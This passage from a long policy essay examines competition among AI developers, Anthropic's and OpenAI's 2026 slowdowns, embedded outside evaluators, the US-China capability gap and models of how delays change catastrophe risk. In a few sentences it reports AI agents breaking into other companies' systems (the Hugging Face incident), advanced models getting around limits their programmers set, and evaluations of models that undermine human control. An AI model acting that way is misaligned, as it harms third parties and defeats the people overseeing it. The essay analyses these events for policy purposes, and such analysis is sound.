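But Anthropic gave up less by withholding the model than it might appear. The restriction applied to public release, so Anthropic could continue research on later models. Some organisations could still use the model, which showed its value to important customers. Anthropic also seems to have had a comfortable lead in the ability that worried it. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its advantage in finding them was less clear. Race models predict that a company with a lead like this can spend two months on safety,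 so the case fits them quite well. It is weak evidence of what Anthropic would have done if a rival had been ready to sell an equally dangerous model the following week.

### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

OpenAI slowed down under less favourable conditions. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

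On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it studied smaller ones. Much other work on Astra had also stopped until staff could move it to more secure computers. OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". At the time, Anthropic's Fable 5 was ahead of every model OpenAI had released.

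OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. It reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful hacking. The release came 27 days after the first warning. Astra still took first place on Epoch's index, although OpenAI later said the pause had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

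The slowdown is evidence that a company can become more careful while it is behind, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was careful enough. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had said it would halt development of a model with Critical hacking ability until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 18 August it was still promising the update, and its 1 September announcement of the rating linked to the 2025 version. OpenAI may well have had adequate safeguards by then, but under the framework its own leadership decides whether they are adequate, and the same leadership wants to release a competitive product.

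OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to stop. Its agents had just attacked another company, and models that can break into other people's computers can break into OpenAI's too. OpenAI faced much of this danger itself, like a drug company whose product poisons its customers. A company has less reason to pause when it would share the danger with everyone else and the danger has not yet caused an embarrassing incident.

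### How much competition explains

If pressure from rivals were the main cause of carelessness, companies should be less careful when they are behind. Anthropic's decisions in the first half of 2026 fit this prediction. It withdrew its promise to pause in February, when OpenAI led Epoch's index, and restricted Mythos Preview in April, when it had an unusually strong model. But OpenAI slowed down in August while it was behind, and Anthropic postponed its next model in November, after OpenAI had roughly caught up. Four decisions by two companies are too few to establish a pattern, and public scores don't show how far ahead each company believed it was.

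In November, Anthropic was more cautious than its written promises required. The race was close, and neither of its two promises to delay clearly applied. Competition could plausibly explain the gap between its promises and its behavior. A company that pauses voluntarily can resume if a rival gets too far ahead, but one that has promised to pause must break its word or lose the race. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their promises weak even when they intend to be careful. This leaves outsiders, including rivals who might slow down in return, with less to rely on.

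Competition is a less convincing explanation for particular lapses. The companies defended the missing reports by saying the models did not need them yet, and OpenAI left some training runs unmonitored because it misjudged where the danger was. A company without rivals could make the same mistakes and might also shorten its tests to earn money sooner. Competition probably makes such mistakes more likely, since people in a hurry have less time to question a convenient judgment. But nobody has compared similar AI companies that face different amounts of competition, so it is impossible to say how many of these lapses would have happened anyway.

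Stronger evidence would be a case in which a company lowered a safeguard it had otherwise planned to keep and named the rival whose conduct prompted the change. If OpenAI ever uses its clause on rivals, its promise to announce the change should put such a case on public record. Google could weigh a rival's weak safeguards in an internal review without outsiders learning that this had affected its decision.

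## The race to the top

Competition can also lead companies to copy each other's good practices. Amodei has built Anthropic's strategy on this effect, which he calls the "race to the top". If the effect is strong enough, rivals will invest in safety without any agreement, because careful companies attract better staff, win customers and earn the trust of regulators. Step 4 of the argument would then be false.

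### How a careful company could change its rivals

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes the theory that led to Anthropic's founding. Under this theory, a company that builds AI carefully shows that responsible practices are possible, and "market-like forces" then push other companies to adopt them. He stresses that this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it is mostly implicit and decentralised, which he thinks is why people underestimate it. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, but considers the race to the top a powerful counterweight.

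Publication is the simplest way for a practice to spread. When Anthropic's researchers described how to cut most of the computation from their filter against jailbreaks, engineers at any other company could read the method. A rival that already wants to prevent misuse has reason to use such a method even if staff and customers don't reward it. But a paper can't make a company spend money on a danger it doesn't take seriously. Companies also have a reason to keep a safety method secret if it would speed up a rival's research.

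Recruits put more direct pressure on rivals. Amodei says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He asks each one to tell the companies they turned down about that practice. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in it once a few candidates have done so. This is plausible because a few companies compete for the same scarce researchers, and a manager who keeps losing them will want to know why.

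Amodei doesn't name a practice that spread this way, though, and a company can become more interested in something without adopting it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may exaggerate. Applicants to Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may cite a safety practice that had little to do with their choice. Recruits can also judge a published policy or a research team much more easily than whether a company rushes its tests, which they may learn only after they join.

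Amodei says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. For example, Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which summarises reporting by Axios, says that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company refused demands from the Pentagon. Users could read about the refusal in the news and download the app in a minute. But around the same time, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and this evidently didn't put them off. Customers seem to reward a dramatic public stand more readily than a careful testing schedule.

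Governments can reward companies that adopt a practice by requiring everyone else to follow it. California, for example, already requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, which companies first did voluntarily. Amodei expects detailed public analyses of risk to improve oversight, and there is some evidence for this. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that an outside assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research had alarmed people in the field, some of whom wanted new regulation.

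According to Atlas Daily, the physicist Max Tegmark, a longtime advocate of AI regulation, argues that AI companies stalled serious regulation for years and so created the race that they now say constrains their choices. He thinks the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. This criticism applies less to Anthropic than to some other companies, since Amodei publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to stop American states from regulating AI.

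### Frameworks, system cards and interpretability teams

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that Anthropic was the first company with a responsible scaling policy, a framework that requires stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous. He said the other companies all followed within a few months. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework three months later, in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's policy.

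The order of publication doesn't prove that Anthropic led the others to follow. *Two Anthropics*, an essay on a personal blog, suggests that large labs under similar regulatory pressure may have developed similar policies in parallel. The dates fit this explanation too. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and Google's framework appeared a few days before the Seoul summit, where 16 companies promised to publish one. Anthropic's example may still have mattered, since it is easier for a government to ask for a document that one company has already written.

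For most of 2026, OpenAI's framework has been stricter in one respect than the Anthropic framework it copied, because it kept a promise to halt development in some cases after Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause. Companies can also copy each other's weaker standards. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that when companies judge their own risks by comparison with rivals, one defector could lead many others to lower their safeguards at once. Standards could also slip in small steps that nobody notices until the risks have built up.

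When companies release a model, they usually publish a system card, which reports on the model's abilities, dangers and safety tests. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023, before any company had a responsible scaling policy, so good practices don't all start at Anthropic. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it reports outside testers' findings in these cards "where possible and relevant". It had given the testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. System cards are now common, but they vary in quality because each company decides what to include. Companies also depart from the practice easily. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late, and OpenAI decided not to write one for GPT-4.1.

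Interpretability is the study of how a model works internally. In an essay on the subject, Amodei compares the goal to an accurate MRI scan of a model and warns that AI is advancing faster than researchers' ability to understand it. He also urges competitors to invest more in the field if they don't want Anthropic to gain a commercial advantage from it. Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who leads its interpretability work, had studied the subject at Google and OpenAI before Anthropic existed, so teams elsewhere are not simply copies of Anthropic's.

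Companies also have commercial reasons to want interpretability. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, an interpretability company, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire now helps OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. A tool that finds hidden faults makes models safer and better as products. Companies would probably develop it even without a race to the top, and it may also speed up the ordinary race.

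### Embedded outside evaluators

The best-documented case dates from 12 September 2026, when Anthropic committed to having embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Altman endorsed Amodei's essay two and a half hours after it appeared, and Altman promised that OpenAI would take on similar evaluators. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Hassabis of Google DeepMind also praised the essay that day. The messages Berkowitz quotes from them contain no promise about evaluators, and Hassabis added that the details "need working through".

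Anthropic first announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). It said each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of OpenAI's agreements.

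| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's plan | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to four questions about models that undermine human control | A handful of models, with selected tests and records |
| Limits on publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

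OpenAI's version clearly gives evaluators less access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI has to approve each person Transluce sends. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx said such conversations matter because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing.

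OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed to plan a more complete assessment in early 2027. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also says it is essential that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

OpenAI's arrangements are stricter than Anthropic's in some ways. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, and gives its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic itself says that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

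METR's first reports from this closer access show both the value and the limits of Anthropic's version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic let METR publish this. But in the companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." So competition limits what the public can learn even from the company that started the practice.

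It is hard to say why OpenAI followed. Altman replied quickly and used Amodei's phrase, "employee-like access", which suggests that Anthropic's example mattered. But in September both companies had also signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its November programme as a way of keeping that pledge and did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that OpenAI is backing away from the stronger promise, though he also credits the company for acting without being forced to.

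The alarm over Hugging Face also gave every company a reason to act. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on finished models could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Politicians were also threatening tougher measures, and Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. These pressures all came within a few weeks, so nobody can separate their effects. Anthropic's example probably shaped what Altman promised, while the accord gave OpenAI a weaker standard it could meet instead.

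### Which costs the race to the top can cover

A safety practice spreads without an agreement between companies if the rewards from staff, customers or regulators exceed its cost. In the earlier pricing example, a company spends 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on computation and has 40 cents left. If a filter adds 1% to the computation, the company needs 1.5% more customers to recover the cost, but if it adds 23.7%, as Anthropic's did in 2025, the company needs 55% more. A good reputation might attract 1.5% more customers but is unlikely to attract 55% more. Cheaper safety methods therefore reduce the burden on the careful company and make rivals more likely to copy it.

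Delays are much harder to reward. In Gan's baseline with three labs, finishing a month later costs a lab about 2.75% of everything it stands to gain, unless the delay also makes its system safer. For a lab with $1 trillion at stake, that is $27.5 billion a month. If the other two labs also delay by a month, the cost falls to about $2.5 billion, because no lab falls behind the others. So a lab that delays first loses about $25 billion a month more if its rivals don't follow than if they do. Each rival gains about half of that $25 billion if it doesn't follow.

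Companies also have less incentive to adopt safety measures that mainly benefit outsiders. A recruit can enjoy working in a well-funded safety team, and a business can value a model that makes fewer mistakes. But if a six-month delay slightly reduces the chance of a worldwide disaster, nearly all the benefit goes to people who will never work for the company or buy anything from it. Customers may even dislike the delay because they have to wait for a better product.

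Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic could have seized "the ChatGPT moment" but chose to release its own chatbot later, partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to start a race. He thinks the delay had real commercial consequences and set the company's culture. It didn't have the same effect on the industry, where the race began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This is an imperfect test of whether one company's restraint spreads to others, since hardly anyone outside Anthropic knew about the decision in time to be influenced by it. But many of the delays that matter most are equally hard for outsiders to see, because they happen before a company has announced a model.

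A race to the top may still produce short delays, particularly when outsiders can check them. Anthropic's 14-day wait is short enough that rivals could match it to please their staff, and embedded evaluators could confirm that they did. If the models of Fudenberg and Koh are right, a race to the top in openness could make mutual restraint easier later, even if it can't produce a long delay by itself.

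The mechanism also puts the most pressure on companies that want the same recruits, customers and reputation. A company that can hire enough people who don't care about safety feels much less pressure. If one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, most of the danger may remain even after four out of five companies adopt a safety practice.

### The trouble with leading

Amodei admits "a real tension" in the strategy. The race to the top works best for the leading company, which can do more to pull others upward, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He says in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

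The qualities that make the leader influential also speed up the race. People want to work for it, customers compare other products with its products, and rivals study what it does. When it releases a better model, rivals have to improve theirs or lose business. Its published research on capability can also help them. The leader might reduce the harm from speeding up the race by hiring people who would otherwise have worked for a less careful competitor, but nobody knows by how much.

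Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic races to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so induces others to do both. He considers its "top" badly inadequate, so he thinks the safety practices that rivals copy aren't worth the extra speed. The case for leading is weaker still if a company can exert some of the same influence from second place. *Two Anthropics* adds that rivals have less incentive to copy Anthropic as it becomes a stronger competitor for revenue and contracts. That seems doubtful for practices that help a company recruit, because rivals that lose staff to a strong competitor have good reason to copy it.

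The net effect of a race to the top on risk depends on how much each extra safety practice reduces risk and how much each month of lost time adds. Amodei says that Anthropic's record validates the strategy overall, though he admits to many mistakes. The record isn't enough to settle the question, because nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic. The practices that have spread most clearly are frameworks, reports and outside evaluation. These make danger easier to notice, but they don't provide the year or two of extra alignment work that Amodei now thinks is necessary.

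### Amodei's call for a slower race

In an earlier essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, because investing in safety was no longer enough.

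He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors, and its progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which convinced him that a more capable group of agents, if equally misaligned, could have caused catastrophic damage. He thought it would be a mistake to treat the incident as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

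His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access, so that outsiders can verify its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic took the first step alone and asked governments to require it of other companies. Amodei wrote that the second step needs the whole industry and the third needs the whole world, though the steps need not happen strictly in that order. In his view, a coordinated slowdown would give companies time to work on alignment "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

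In the November sequel he wrote that Anthropic's "theory of change remains the same today", but that faster progress had made its trade-offs more severe. He still considered stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable. He proposed principles for legislation and announced the 14-day wait and the six-week delay as first steps towards following them voluntarily.

### Concession or extension

Amodei can be read as conceding much of the case for coordination. If competition for staff, customers and reputation made companies careful enough, they would not need a common limit on speed. His remark about commercial advantage also implies that a company would lose some of it by slowing down alone. This is close to steps 3 and 4 of the argument, and it comes from someone with much to gain from showing that the race to the top is sufficient.

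He presents the plan as an extension of the race to the top, which is partly right. He says the founding theory already included advocating for "appropriate societal guardrails" and choosing to build AI at the pace needed to get it right. By waiting, Anthropic can show rivals and legislators that a waiting period is practical, just as its first framework gave others a document to copy. A government can then make the waiting period a rule.

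The two readings are compatible if safety work is considered separately from the time it needs. Amodei still expects companies to compete on evaluators, filters and alignment research, but he no longer expects competition to provide enough time. His theory of change is still that Anthropic can influence the industry by acting first, though it has changed if he ever thought that influence would be enough. He doesn't fully accept step 5, because Anthropic is doing alignment work now and does not claim that the work must wait for an agreement.

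Critics doubt that the industry should lead this effort at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei means what he writes but puts his commercial ambitions first. Karpf writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public" and that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them if they get in its way. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned".

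Karpf is particularly sceptical of embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have influence because the government requires them and can impose severe fines. Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what Anthropic's employees earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earn the same, the money will come from funders with a stake in the company. He likens the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose Enron's fraud. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke.

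The reports METR published in November partly answer this. Its evaluators publicly disagreed with their host about a warning threshold, which is not how Arthur Andersen behaved. But Anthropic controlled most of the important evidence, and METR could disclose only that the redactions mattered. Anthropic's later delays show that Amodei was willing to give up some speed. Karpf's point about authority is therefore stronger than his prediction of capture, which will take years to test.

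Other sceptics suspect a commercial motive for the slowdown. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, writes that the leading labs may be sincere but would also benefit from time to deal with the imbalances that fast-improving models have created. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, this would show they wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic's 14-day wait meets this challenge in a small way. But a company that believed the argument for coordination would also refuse to delay for long on its own, so a refusal can't reveal its motives.

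A shared slowdown benefits whoever is ahead, because it slows the companies trying to catch up. That is a good reason for a government to write the rules itself and to ask companies other than the leader for advice. This benefit to the leader doesn't reduce the danger or show that the race to the top can provide the extra time needed.

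## Races between companies inside races between countries

AI development is a nested race, in which companies compete for a market inside countries that compete for power. A government could give alignment researchers more time by slowing all its AI companies at once, so that none fell behind another. But companies abroad would carry on, and the government may fear the country they belong to. It may therefore be unwilling to risk a delay that every company at home could accept.

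### How each race changes the other

A government that fears a foreign rival has a reason not to restrain its own companies. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described "a race to achieve global dominance", mainly with China, and called for fewer rules on AI companies. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that the administration had become more careful by June 2026, partly because advanced models had got around limits their programmers had set. Even so, the order Trump signed that month relies on companies to volunteer. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), companies can give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licences.

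When the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump pushed back. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists his opposition among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown and reports that the White House doesn't want to lose its edge over China. The White House accord that month let each company set its own pace. The government also had an economic reason to be wary of a slowdown. Martin notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that investment in AI may make up as much as 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, so a slowdown would affect the whole economy.

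Companies can use the government's fear of falling behind China to oppose regulation. Legislators will probably listen more closely to a company that says a rule would help China than to one that says it would reduce profits. Some people who make this argument mean it. Amodei once made it, and he now asks for rules that would slow his own company. But an insincere company would give the same warning, so officials can't easily tell which companies to believe.

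Competition between American companies tempts them to neglect safety, but it also helps to produce the country's lead. The companies overtake each other every couple of months, and the country stays ahead even when one of them has a setback. A slowdown would use that lead to give the companies months in which they could do more safety work.

Competition between companies reduces some of a country's lead, because companies release models early to win customers and foreign rivals can then learn from them. One way to do this is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that the White House and the leading American labs have accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of illicit distillation.

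Chinese companies race each other too. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) sees only three American companies at the frontier, but dozens of Chinese companies that build competitive models and compete as hard with each other as with foreign rivals. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered the race in June 2026 with a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month, the model was in the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

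Chinese investors also reward progress. Z.ai, founded by researchers from Tsinghua University, was worth $7 billion when it sold shares to the public in January 2026 and $65 billion by mid-July, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its revenue in 2025 was $105 million.

To slow its AI industry, the Chinese government would have to restrain many more companies than the American government would. It would also struggle to withdraw a dangerous model after release. Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops* that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them.

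### How far behind China is

Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI range from almost nothing to about nine months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the leading American models. In early 2026, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were four months behind on Epoch AI's general index. Mantell and Stewart put them six to seven months behind on cybersecurity in October. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the gap may reach nine months, and pointed to export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation.

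Other reports describe a near tie. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" and gave the best American model a lead of 2.7% in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, put the difference at about 3% in October.

On Epoch's index, a gap of 3% of the leaders' score is about five points, or more than four months of progress at the usual rate. So the percentages and the estimates in months may conflict less than they seem to.

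Which country looks ahead also depends on what people test. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot had "all but erased" the American lead, after it beat American models at writing the visible parts of websites. A few days later, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In their simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5.

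All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), as saying that the gap may be widening because American companies have many such models. Seven months is a reasonable working estimate of the gap, but four or nine would also be easy to defend.

### What a domestic rule can add

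The longest delay a leader can accept is its lead divided by its rival's enmity, whether the rivals are companies or countries. If two American companies are two months apart and the follower's enmity is 0.5, the leader can accept a delay of 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 months on its own. If the United States is seven months ahead of China, and China's enmity is 0.9, the country can accept a delay of 7 ÷ 0.9, or about 7.8 months. A rule that slows every American company equally would therefore let the leading company delay about 3.8 months longer than it could alone.

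If adequate safety work takes less than four months, the leading company can do it without any rule. If the work takes between four and 7.8 months, a domestic rule is enough. If it takes longer, the United States needs China to slow down as well. The table shows how these limits change.

| Case | Leading company alone | Country with a domestic rule | Added by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign lead of 7 months, as above | 4.0 months | 7.8 months | 3.8 months |
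| Foreign lead of 4 months | 4.0 months | 4.4 months | 0.4 months |
| Foreign lead of 2 months | 2.2 months | 2.2 months | None |
| Foreign lead of 7 months, with domestic enmity at 0.9 and foreign enmity at 0.5 | 2.2 months | 14.0 months | 11.8 months |

If the foreign lead falls below 3.6 months, a domestic rule adds nothing, because the foreign rival already limits a company acting alone more than its domestic rivals do. A domestic rule is most useful when companies mind losing to each other more than the foreign country minds losing to them. This could happen if the companies want the same customers, while the foreign government expects to have equally good systems soon after losing.

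China's enmity therefore matters as much as how far behind it is. With a seven-month lead, the United States could spend a year on alignment only if China's enmity were 0.58 or less, and two years only if it were 0.29 or less. A domestic rule probably cannot provide Amodei's "year or two" of extra time unless Chinese leaders fear a disaster much more than they fear an American victory.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

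The seven-month gap is the time since American models were as good as Chinese models are now. A government considering a pause needs to know instead how long China would take to reach the current American level. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps, and notes that the forward-looking gap is more uncertain because it is a forecast.

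Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the forward-looking gap. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so if the leader halts, the follower learns less from it each month, and closing the last part of the gap depends on the follower's own research.

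Let u be the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader halts. If both countries had been moving at the same steady speed, the catch-up time is the lead multiplied by

(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u.

If the leader halts, a follower that learns nothing from it catches up in exactly the length of the lead. A follower that gets four times as much progress from diffusion as from its own research takes twice that long. In Gan's baseline, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. Both numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan worked backwards from them to find that diffusion would have to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress.

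This baseline probably gives China too little research of its own. It sets the follower's research at 13% of the leader's pace, which in the model takes only 1.7% as much computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Tanner and colleagues cite a United Nations panel's figures of 75% and 15% for the 500 largest AI supercomputers. By these figures, China has between 14% and 20% as much AI computing power as the United States.

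If Chinese researchers used it equally well, they would work at 37% to 45% of the American pace by Gan's formula. Gan also tried followers working at 27% and 42% of the leader's pace, and they caught up in 9.1 and 7.6 months. So about eight months is a better guess than twelve for the time to catch up.

The spread of ideas alone is unlikely to close the gap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that borrowed ideas probably can't make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. Even a company that understood a rival's methods immediately might need three months to train its own version, while the rival moved further ahead.

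### Domestic rules that raise the danger

In Gan's model of three labs with no foreign rival, the best common rule cuts capability research to 0.06% of the labs' computing power. If a foreign follower is racing, a country that adopted this rule would lose its lead after about 13.6 months.

To stay ahead until it finished, the country would have to keep at least 0.85% of its computing power on capability research. It would finish in 47 months, and the chance of a catastrophe in either country would be 72%, compared with 80% if both raced. Most of the remaining danger would come from the follower. Gan assumes that the follower's safety knowledge grows only half as fast as the leader's would at full speed, and a slow leader gives the follower years to build powerful systems.

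The form of a domestic rule can matter more than how strict it is. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe while the follower races, split by which country's systems cause it. The figures are rounded, so the parts don't always add up to the total.

| What the leading country does | Chance of catastrophe | Caused by the leader's systems | Caused by the follower's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% |
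| Pauses for 12 months and continues safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% |
| Spends 5% of its computing power on capability research and 25% on safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| Slows down whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| Makes researchers use models from some months earlier | 87% | 51% | 36% |

If nobody else is racing, a risk ceiling lowers the leader's own chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and a rule that researchers must use older models lowers it to 68%. But both slow the leader mainly towards the end, when its systems are most capable, which gives the follower time to almost catch up and run dangerous systems of its own. An early pause, by contrast, delays the leader while the follower's systems are still weak, and a fixed limit on research spreads the delay over the whole period.

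This is a reason for caution about the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei has proposed, which also keeps researchers on older models. A short wait would presumably do less harm than the rule in Gan's table, but lawmakers should check its effect near the end of the race as well as how many days it adds.

The table generously assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI to stop the other's. If both countries carry on until they finish, the 12-month pause still leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe, hardly better than the 99% from a race. That chance falls to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety. A country that slows down alone therefore has a selfish reason to give its safety research to its rival.

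### When a country that is behind takes more risk

Gan's model fixes the follower's behaviour in advance, so falling behind never makes the follower more reckless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, falling behind can have that effect, so a wider gap between leader and follower makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high.

The two models have different implications for export controls and stronger security. In Gan's model, halving the flow of knowledge to the follower lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. If the leader uses all the extra time to pause, the chance of catastrophe falls from 29% to 18%. But Stafford and colleagues give a reason to worry that the same policy would push China to take risks if its enmity is as high as 0.9. A government can't tell which effect would be larger without knowing how its rival views losing the race.

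The evidence from Chinese companies is inconclusive. When testers from the UK AISI and CAISI asked Kimi K3 to hack into systems, its safeguards did not stop it from trying. This shows weak protection, but a company can neglect safeguards for reasons other than being behind. DW reports that Chinese companies responded to American limits on chips by focusing on open models that run on "good enough" technology, which suggests thrift more than desperation.

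Emery-Xu and colleagues found that knowing a rival's strength can make a race more dangerous when small advantages decide it. If two countries' agreement collapsed after inspectors had revealed that they were almost level, that knowledge could therefore make the race between them more dangerous.

### The time to answer a secret advance

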